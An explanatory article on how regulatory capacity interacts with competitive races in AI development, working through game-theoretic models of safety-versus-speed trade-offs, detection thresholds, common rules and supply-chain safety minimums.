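# Regulatory Capacity and Competitive Racing in Emerging Technologies

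## What regulatory capacity and competitive racing mean

Regulatory capacity is a regulator's ability to make rules and enforce them. Competitive racing occurs when developers hurry a new technology, giving up some safety to save time, because arriving first brings a large extra reward. The two subjects have largely separate literatures. Economists have modelled races for patents since the late 1970s, while political scientists have studied why some agencies can enforce their rules and others, under much the same law, cannot. Both subjects bear on the practical question of whether a capable regulator weakens the pressure to sacrifice safety for speed, and how that pressure affects the regulator.

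The question predates artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has made it pressing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that other heads of American AI firms soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

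### When competition becomes a race

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. Most competition between firms does not fit this definition. The larger the first-mover advantage, the more a month's lead is worth. The advantage is large where the leader can patent its invention or keep it secret, where customers find it hard to switch, or where the leader can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals, but small where latecomers can copy the leader's research and watch how the market responds before committing. The paper leaves open whether AI development has a strong first-mover advantage. If it does not, firms have less to gain from speed, and therefore from skimping on safety.

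A race can also have no fixed end. Firms may compete to stay ahead of one another rather than to reach a particular invention, and they then have an incentive to hurry for as long as the gap between them stays small.

Competition can reward safety. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safer one, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition among AI companies will induce considerable safety investment against many types of accident. This incentive fails when buyers cannot see the danger or when it falls on other people. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the danger that one developer's speed creates for others a "hazard externality". For competition to erode safety, skimping on it must also give a developer a real advantage. In the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to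 the Precipice* (2013), teams take fewer risks when skill matters more than risk-taking in deciding who wins.

A competitive race is a contest in which arriving first brings a large extra reward, so competitors have reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Many rivalries don't fit that definition. A price war, for example, hurts the firms that wage it but mostly benefits their customers.

### Capacity and stringency

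In *Even Giants Need a Club*, Bach and Newman (2005) define regulatory capacity as a jurisdiction's ability to write rules for its own markets, check whether firms follow them, and enforce them against firms that don't. They found that market size alone poorly explained why the United States and the European Union succeed in exporting some of their rules but not others. A large market makes the possible penalty large, but the chance of suffering it depends on whether the jurisdiction can credibly threaten to discover violations and enforce its rules. They divide capacity into expertise, legal authority to impose sanctions, and coherence, meaning that one agency is clearly in charge.

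Bach and Newman multiply these components instead of adding them, so an agency with a zero on any one has no capacity. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agency with 0.5 on every component would have a capacity of 0.125. An agency with 0.9 for expertise and coherence but 0.1 for sanctions would have only 0.081. Bach and Newman defend the multiplication by intuition and do not estimate it. The intuition is a good one, because an agency with excellent engineers is still easy to ignore if it cannot punish anyone.

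Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Capacity in regulation*, write that an agency has to diagnose and forecast developments, organise its own processes, monitor and enforce, and bring scattered parties together. This work takes steady money, technical skill, enough staff and access to information. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) adds independence from political and corporate influence. Regulatory capacity also depends on legal powers.

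Stringency is how demanding the rules are on paper, whether or not anyone can enforce them. Lodge and Mennicken observe that regulators with similar statutory powers perform differently. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation law, concludes that formal powers alone do not indicate enforcement capacity.

A strict law can affect developers less than a modest one if the country lacks the capacity to enforce it. Suppose that a month's lead over rivals is worth $2 million to a developer. A strict country requires twelve months of safety testing and fines violators $200 million, but it has almost no inspectors, so its detection probability, the chance that it catches a violator, is 1 percent. Skipping the tests gains the developer $24 million and costs it an expected $2 million in fines. A more modest country requires three months of testing and fines violators $30 million,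 but its inspectors catch half of them. Skipping the tests there gains $6 million and costs an expected $15 million. A developer that cares only about money would do the three months of testing under the modest law and none under the strict one. The strict country would need a detection probability above 12 percent for its law to change the developer's decision.

If the race intensifies until a month's lead is worth $6 million, skipping three months of tests gains a developer $18 million. The expected fine is still $15 million, so developers in the modest country stop testing too, although neither the law nor the inspectorate has changed. A regulator with enough capacity for an ordinary market may therefore need more during a race.

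*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reviews studies in which firms complied at fairly high rates even when enforcement seemed unlikely, out of a sense of duty or concern for their reputation. It is less clear whether these motives persist when a rival is about to take the whole prize.

### How capacity could slow a race

The most direct route is a common rule, meaning a limit or minimum standard that binds every competitor. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) quotes a 1969 *Newsweek* report on professional ice hockey players, who played without helmets even though a hockey stick had just injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that it was foolish to go without one but said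 he did so because the others did, and that if the league required helmets "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". The rule would remove only the advantage of playing unprotected and leave the game as competitive as before. Restraint by one competitor does much less. In Gan's model, when a single AI laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way.

A common rule needs enforcement to keep all firms following it. In some of the situations Schelling diagrams, the advantage of not cooperating grows as more people cooperate, so when most firms obey a rule, the rest can be more tempted to break it.

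Inspection can also influence firms that have no wish to cheat, by assuring them that their rivals are complying. Thornton and colleagues surveyed 233 American firms about penalties for environmental crimes and found that most already complied. They concluded that news of a penalty served these firms less as a threat than as reassurance that compliance was not foolish. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, similarly said that 20 percent of people would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would go along as long as officials caught and punished the 5 percent. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know how capable their rivals are often take greater risks than teams that do not. Regulators who publish what they learn may therefore calm a race by showing that a rival obeys the rules, but intensify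 it by revealing that the rival is a week behind.

Approval requirements make developers satisfy a regulator before selling a product. This delays unsafe products and gives the reward for being first to the first product that passes, so a developer gains nothing by rushing a product that is then rejected. The approach depends on regulators' ability to assess a system's risk. Without that ability, Askell and colleagues warn, they may be too strict or too lenient. A requirement that applies at the point of sale also does not cover work inside the laboratory. This matters for AI because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

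Finally, compliance costs may reduce the number of competing teams. Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer teams usually means less danger, though not under every assumption about what the teams know. This route depends more on how strict regulation is than on regulatory capacity, and greater capacity may even weaken it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that expert regulators can often achieve the same aims at lower cost to firms, which would keep more firms in the race. This is also the route that most worries those who think regulation protects incumbents.

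### How regulation can feed a race, and racing weaken regulators

Rules take time to write, so firms can anticipate them. *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) found that sales of heavy trucks in the United States spiked just before tighter emission standards took effect in 2007, as buyers brought their purchases forward. A developer could likewise respond to a coming approval requirement by releasing early.

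Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate easily, so national rules might set off regulatory competition, in which jurisdictions or agencies compete to attract firms. This competition can loosen or tighten rules. Producers who must meet a strict standard at home have reason to push for the same standard abroad, and Bach and Newman describe how they ally with activists to get it. Large markets help because foreign firms will accept a lot of regulation to keep selling there.

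A third response is to weaken the regulator. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, which is the argument such lobbyists would use. When this kind of pressure shifts a regulator's decisions toward the interests of the firms it oversees, the result is called regulatory capture.

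Delegation means handing inspection or certification to private parties or to the regulated firm itself. Agencies often choose it for a legitimate reason, a lack of staff, but it can lead to capture. Agencies that delegate still need capacity. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) argues that public bodies need people, technical competence and access to information both to conduct their own audits and to oversee those of others.

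A correlation across industries between weak regulators and intense racing is not enough to establish which causes the other. If racing weakens regulators, the correlation would appear even if no regulator had ever slowed a race.

### Why disasters confuse the picture

A disaster frightens customers, investors and engineers, which slows a race even without new regulation. It also leads legislatures to pass laws and hire inspectors. Anyone who compares the years before and after a disaster will therefore see regulation strengthen and conduct become safer at the same time, and may credit the regulator with caution that the disaster would have produced anyway.

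Hockey shows both effects at once. *Newsweek* expected helmets to spread only through fear of injuries like Green's or through a rule making them mandatory. After seeing Green, his teammate Don Awrey said he would wear a helmet from then on, but Schelling notes that viewers of the local television channel knew he did not. Fear faded in that case, which suggests studying what happens some years after a disaster, when alarm has passed but the inspectors remain. It would also be useful to compare places that heard the same news but had different regulators, or to follow an agency whose budget changed for reasons unrelated to any accident.

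### Speed, safety effort and harm

Saying that regulation "worked" can mean that it slowed development, led developers to put more effort into safety, or reduced harm. These effects don't always occur together. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment, meaning a safety promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's analysis, it could reduce risk by raising safety effort and still leave the race as fast as before, because each laboratory would gain just as much from hurrying.

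Slower development is not always safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a system in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger system with unknown properties, which builds up with each gain in capability. Delay gives safety research time to reduce both, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems already in use, so waiting helps only if the research reduces the danger by more than the extra exposure adds. Delay can also do harm when the danger is small, because people go without the benefits, as patients do when a useful medicine arrives a year late. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that fast, incautious development is better for the whole population when the risk of disaster is low compared with the speed gained.

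Safety effort is the hardest of these to measure. A company that makes its product more reliable improves both safety and quality, and its accounts rarely show how much it spent on each.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about prizes, dangers and detection. They let researchers hold everything else fixed, which is impossible in studies of real industries, but they cannot establish that real developers fit the assumptions.

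Laboratory experiments replace ideal players with real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe moves paid participants more and advanced them faster, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. Because the setback affected only the participant, the experiment can show how people trade speed against risk to themselves, but not how they treat danger to others, which is the main worry about AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that models and experiments apply to real development only to the extent that the conditions they represent exist in it.

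Field studies cover real inspections, fines and firms, and good ones can separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of the rule. Much of this work concerns pollution and similar hazards in established industries, where a slow firm loses some profit but rarely the whole market. It is therefore strong evidence about whether enforcement changes behavior, but weaker evidence about races. Historical cases include races and the accidents, lobbying and new agencies that accompanied them, but there are few such cases, and they differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate a cause from any one of them.

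AI has the shortest record, but it provides the most direct evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures by early 2026, though evidence on how well these work over the long term was limited. The record can show how fast companies move and some of what they do about safety, but it offers only indirect signs about catastrophic harm, which has not occurred.

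## Models of races with an effective regulator

An invented race between two firms shows how much detection a regulator needs. The firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to develop either safely or fast. Firms that make the same choice have an even chance of winning, but a fast firm beats a safe one 80 percent of the time. Developing fast also risks a disaster that wipes out the prize. The risk is zero if both firms are safe, 10 percent if one is fast and 20 percent if both are.

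A firm's expected winnings are the prize multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance that no disaster occurs. If only one firm is fast, for example, it can expect 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 50 | 18 |
| Firm is fast | 72 | 40 |

Without a regulator, going fast raises a firm's expected winnings from 50 to 72 against a safe rival and from 18 to 40 against a fast one. Both firms therefore go fast and expect 40 each, although each would expect 50 if both stayed safe.

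Now suppose a regulator catches fast firms with a given detection probability and voids the prize of any it catches. The punishment comes too late to change the risk of disaster, and the rival does not inherit the prize. A firm with a safe rival gains 22 by speeding up but risks losing all 72, so speeding up stops being worthwhile once the detection probability exceeds 22/72, or about 31 percent. A firm with a fast rival also gains 22 by speeding up but has only 40 to lose, so deterring it requires a detection probability above 22/40, or 55 percent.

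When the detection probability is between 31 and 55 percent, the outcome depends on where the firms start. At 40 percent, for example, two safe firms stay safe and two fast firms stay fast. A regulator that is in place before a race begins therefore needs less capacity than one that arrives during the race. A temporary crackdown could also have a lasting effect. If the detection probability rose above 55 percent for long enough to make both firms safe, anything above 31 percent would then keep them safe.

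The gap between the thresholds comes from the form of the penalty. A fixed fine that a firm pays whether or not it wins would work equally well in both situations, because an expected fine above 22 outweighs the gain from speed in each. But a fixed fine deters less as the prize grows. With a prize of 1,000, the expected fine would have to exceed 220, while the thresholds for voiding the prize would still be 31 and 55 percent. A regulator could also give the voided prize to a rival not caught cheating. Staying safe against a fast rival would then be much more attractive, and a detection probability above 31 percent would be enough wherever the firms started.

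### Capability, safety and enmity

Real developers can choose from more than two speeds, and some are more capable than others. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose any level of safety from 0, meaning no precautions, to 1, meaning complete safety. They also give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and it causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, because teams differ in capability by more than they can gain by skimping on safety.

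A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival winning. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose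 complete safety.

Additional teams raise the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 when there are two teams and 1/5 when there are five, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

Information can raise the risk as well. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

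| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to choose a safety level that is lower than the leader's by more than Δ, the leader's advantage in capability. The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, where e is enmity, without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to do this. With an enmity of 1 and an advantage of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster.

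More teams can sometimes make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. A regulator that reduced the number of teams would raise the risk slightly in that case, but the risk is already low.

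None of these teams faces a regulator, but a common rule is easy to add. If a regulator could hold every team to a safety of at least 0.9, the risk of disaster could not exceed 10 percent. If every team chose that minimum, the most capable would still win, because the rule would lower every score by the same amount.

Another approach is to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's profits go to causes the losers also value. If firms pledge half of the profits and consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls by 37.5 percent, and a leader that would have chosen a safety of 0.3 chooses 0.48 instead.

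The pledge works only if firms expect the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues argue that firms gain enough from the pledge to look for ways to make it credible, but they acknowledge that a firm with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The pledge would then need a capable enforcer after a firm had won, when enforcement would be hardest.

### The number of firms and their resources

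Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

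When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The same critical number of firms determines whether limiting computing power and other resources helps. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are few firms, because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but more dangerous if there are many. A regulator that capped computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would require a regulator with good information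 about the industry, and it would protect incumbents, which critics of AI regulation fear.

The model gives more reason for optimism about firms that slow down voluntarily. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all can be better off. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed could also encourage private competitors to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such policies help in some environments but not all. A public project that tried to win regardless of the risks would presumably act as one more competitor.

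Their model also suggests that companies in a race might ask for regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the two-firm game, a regulator that keeps both firms safe raises each firm's expected winnings from 40 to 50. But if only one firm were exempt from the rule, it could expect 72. A company can therefore sincerely want a strict rule for its industry and still lobby for its own exemption.

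### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan builds a quantitative model of a race between three AI laboratories. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. It uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

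In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent, which makes delay worthwhile. Most of the danger also comes late. If the laboratories go at full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the last three months account for three-quarters of the danger.

Two forces push a laboratory to hurry anyway. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which Gan assumes to be half of the industry's final value. A laboratory that arrives a year before two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three. The other is the hazard externality, meaning that each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds.

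To compare these forces, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of H means the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, so a 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

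Under a common rule that maximizes the laboratories' joint value, a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.0025, just enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A laboratory deciding alone counts only a third of the danger, so it requires three times as much, 0.0075. Fear of losing the contest adds 0.075, for a total of about 0.083, or 33 times the common rule's threshold. The general formula for the threshold of a laboratory deciding alone is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

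| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule greatly reduces risk by nearly ending capability research, at least as a share of computing power. A rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would still leave the risk at 47 percent.

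Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If one laboratory cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about 27 percent as large as the one under the common rule. If a laboratory slows only slightly, its rivals hardly react in the baseline, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller. Gan is therefore less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one cautious firm can do.

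Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Suppose the Accord's safety audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The racing laboratories would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because better safety makes speed less dangerous. This would offset part of the safety improvement, and the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on capability research, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. Gan assumes the extra safety effort and does not estimate how much of it the Accord's audits would produce.

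Immediate publication could replace the common rule in this model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of advancing their shared knowledge. They would then slow to the coordinated pace without a limit on research. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private. What they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

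These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend 50 percent on capability research. The model therefore shows what a common rule would do if laboratories raced this hard, but provides no evidence that they do. It measures the rule's effects only on the laboratories' own interests, leaving out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

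The relative importance of the contest and the hazard externality also depends on the assumed danger. When the risk at full speed is 75 percent, eliminating the contest while keeping the hazard externality closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Eliminating the contest after the hazard externality has been removed closes only 39 percent, so the average is 65 percent. When the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the average drops to 44 percent, although the common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 percent.

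If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, the laboratories would use more than half of their computing power for capability research even without a prize for arriving early. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is that low, making developers pay for the harm they cause to others may slow them more than shrinking the prize would.

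### Mutual restraint and hidden progress

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei, Anthropic's head, added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether firms could restrain each other without a government.

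In this model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady speed. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. Each firm sees what the other is doing and can change its speed at any time. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research.

If the hazard beyond that safe level is low, the firms race. If it is high, a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival does not, so the firms cannot keep racing forever. In between, either racing or pacing can last. When the hazard beyond the safe level is constant, this middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research relative to the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers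 them. If g is 1/2, α is 2 and β is 1, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.5, but racing can persist until the hazard reaches 1.

This middle range resembles the range between 31 and 55 percent in the two-firm game, except that firms fear the disaster instead of a penalty. A regulator might only need to get both firms to slow down together, because each would then have its own reason not to speed up. Faster safety research lowers both ends of the range, so funding it would make pacing easier to sustain.

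Secrecy makes pacing harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that see each other's progress only after a fixed lag, when a rival deploys a model it has developed internally. A firm can then race unnoticed for the length of the lag and keep the lead it gains, even if its rival responds at full speed. For hazards in the middle range, pacing may last only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag, and the paper's example is METR, an organization that assesses AI systems. When the hazard is low, however, the firms race no matter how much they know about each other.

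Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond, so a firm that expects its rival to notice has less reason to break away. Information about rivals is therefore more likely to help when firms have time to react before the race is over.

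Even then, partial transparency can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm which stops developing can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race until a disaster occurs. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

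This temptation can determine the outcome when firms suspect that their rivals might never stop. In one numerical example, each firm believes there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. The two can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.6 periods. In such a situation, a regulator would have to improve monitoring a great deal for it to help.

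### What the models assume about the regulator

Most of these models contain no regulator. Gan's common rule sets every laboratory's research share at no cost and with full compliance. Gan acknowledges that a laboratory could improve its odds by advancing in secret. It would be strongly tempted to do so, because at the pace of the common rule an extra month of delay removes only 0.0025 of hazard, far below the 0.083 that a racing laboratory requires. The regulator would also have to distinguish a laboratory that spends 0.06 percent of its computing power on capability research from one that spends a few percent, even though the same chips can serve customers.

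The two-firm game includes detection but assumes that the regulator never punishes a safe firm. If the regulator wrongly voided the prizes of 10 percent of safe winners, staying safe would be less attractive, and the thresholds would rise from 31 to 37.5 percent and from 55 to 59.5 percent. The game also assumes that firms know the detection probability and that the regulator can always take the prize away. The second assumption is doubtful if winning makes a firm very powerful.

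The game also puts both firms under the same regulator. Suppose one of them is in another country, beyond the regulator's reach, and always goes fast. The regulator then needs a detection probability above 55 percent to deter the domestic firm from going fast. If it succeeds, the domestic firm's expected winnings are only 18, and a 10 percent risk of disaster remains. The domestic firm would have good reason to move abroad or to demand weaker rules.

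The game excludes that response because it fixes the regulator's capacity in advance. The firms cannot spend part of their expected prize on lobbying or hiring away inspectors. The detection probability also stays the same however fast they develop. In practice, a regulator that needs six months to assess a system would fall behind if developers released a new one every three months.

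## Models in which regulation fails or backfires

The rules considered so far bind every firm in a race, but regulators often regulate only one firm in a supply chain. For example, a software company might buy a general-purpose AI model and adapt it to screen hospital patients, and a health regulator would naturally set a safety standard for the finished tool. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves that such a standard can make the tool less safe even if everyone obeys it.

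### A minimum standard that lowers safety

In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose product with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer final product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each equal improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose the final product earns 2 for each unit of safety, the firms split this equally, and adding x units costs x²/2. Each firm then receives 1 per unit, whichever firm added it. A firm keeps adding safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at one unit. Without rules, the developer and the specialist each add 1 unit, for a total of 2, and each firm earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

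Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's final product to have a safety of at least 1.8. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, even though the product already met the requirement. Before the rule, a specialist that received a product with no safety would have added only one unit. With the rule, it must add 1.8, so the developer can invest nothing and still earn 1.8, which is more than the 1.5 it earned before. The specialist spends 1.62 to earn 1.8, so it narrowly stays in business.

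| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimum of 1.8 on the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Minimum of 2.6 on the specialist | 0.32 | 2.28 | 2.6 | 2.55 | 0 |
| Minimums of 1.2 on the developer and 2.6 on the final product | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.88 | 1.62 |

In this example, any safety minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. If the minimum is below 1.5, the developer does better by investing as before. If it is above 2, safety rises, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist from quitting.

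Minimums on both firms work much better. If the rules require a safety level of 1.2 from the developer and 2.6 in the final product, safety rises to 2.6 and both firms earn more than they did without rules. A promise alone would not have achieved this. If the developer added 1.2 on trust, the specialist would add 1 instead of 1.4, because that would raise its own profit from 1.62 to 1.7. The developer would then earn 1.48, slightly less than without rules. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this is one reason firms sometimes call for regulation. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company might want a rule because it binds rivals, whereas here the rule binds a business partner.

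The equal split simplifies the paper's model, in which the firms bargain over their shares after they learn the rules and before they invest. A specialist facing a profit of 0.18 could therefore demand more. But Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives each firm part of the revenue, some minimum on the specialist alone lowers safety. The range of harmful minimums is narrower when the specialist's share is larger. They also prove that for any such split, some pair of slightly higher minimums, one for each firm, benefits both firms.

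To avoid a badly placed rule of this kind, the regulator needs to know what level of safety the firms would reach on their own, because the harmful minimums lie just below it. More enforcement would not fix the rule. If nobody enforced the minimum of 1.8, the specialist would again stop after one unit and the developer would have to keep investing.

The result depends on the specialist being able to make up for the developer's neglect. A standard for the final product would force the developer to remove any danger that only it could remove. The model also has no race, since it has one developer and no reward for finishing early. A specialist that could switch to a more careful developer would be harder to exploit.

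### When the danger is too small to justify delay

A well-placed rule can still do harm if it slows developers more than the danger warrants. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to work out when this happens. In this approach, players copy others who earn more instead of calculating the best strategy.

The simulated developers compete in pairs. Safe developers pay for precautions and advance at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers skip that expense and advance at a higher speed, s, but risk a disaster that destroys everything they have earned. In each round, an unsafe developer may also be exposed and lose that round's sales. A third type of developer starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

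In a short race, the prize matters far more than sales along the way. Suppose it is worth 10,000 and takes 100 rounds to reach at the safe speed, or two-thirds as long at an unsafe speed of 1.5. Two safe developers have an even chance of winning, so each earns an average of 50 per round. Two unsafe developers would each earn 75 because they finish sooner, but a 60 percent risk of disaster reduces this to 30. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, which gets nothing. Leaving out sales and the cost of precautions, which are small here, the average earnings per round are:

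| Risk of disaster | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a risk of 60 percent, developers would all earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe practice spreads because an unsafe developer does better against either type of rival. Regulation is needed in this case. At 90 percent, safe practice tends to spread by imitation, so a rule would mostly require what developers already do. At 20 percent, unsafe practice spreads and developers earn more because of it. A rule that forced them all to be safe would delay the prize and cut their earnings from 60 to 50.

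More generally, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, but imitation favors safety only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), regulation is therefore useful when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. If they are three times as fast, the range is 67 to 89 percent. Developers that copy their rivals barely change these results, because an unsafe rival gains a winning lead in the first round. Additional competitors raise the top of the range, because one unsafe developer can beat a group of safe ones.

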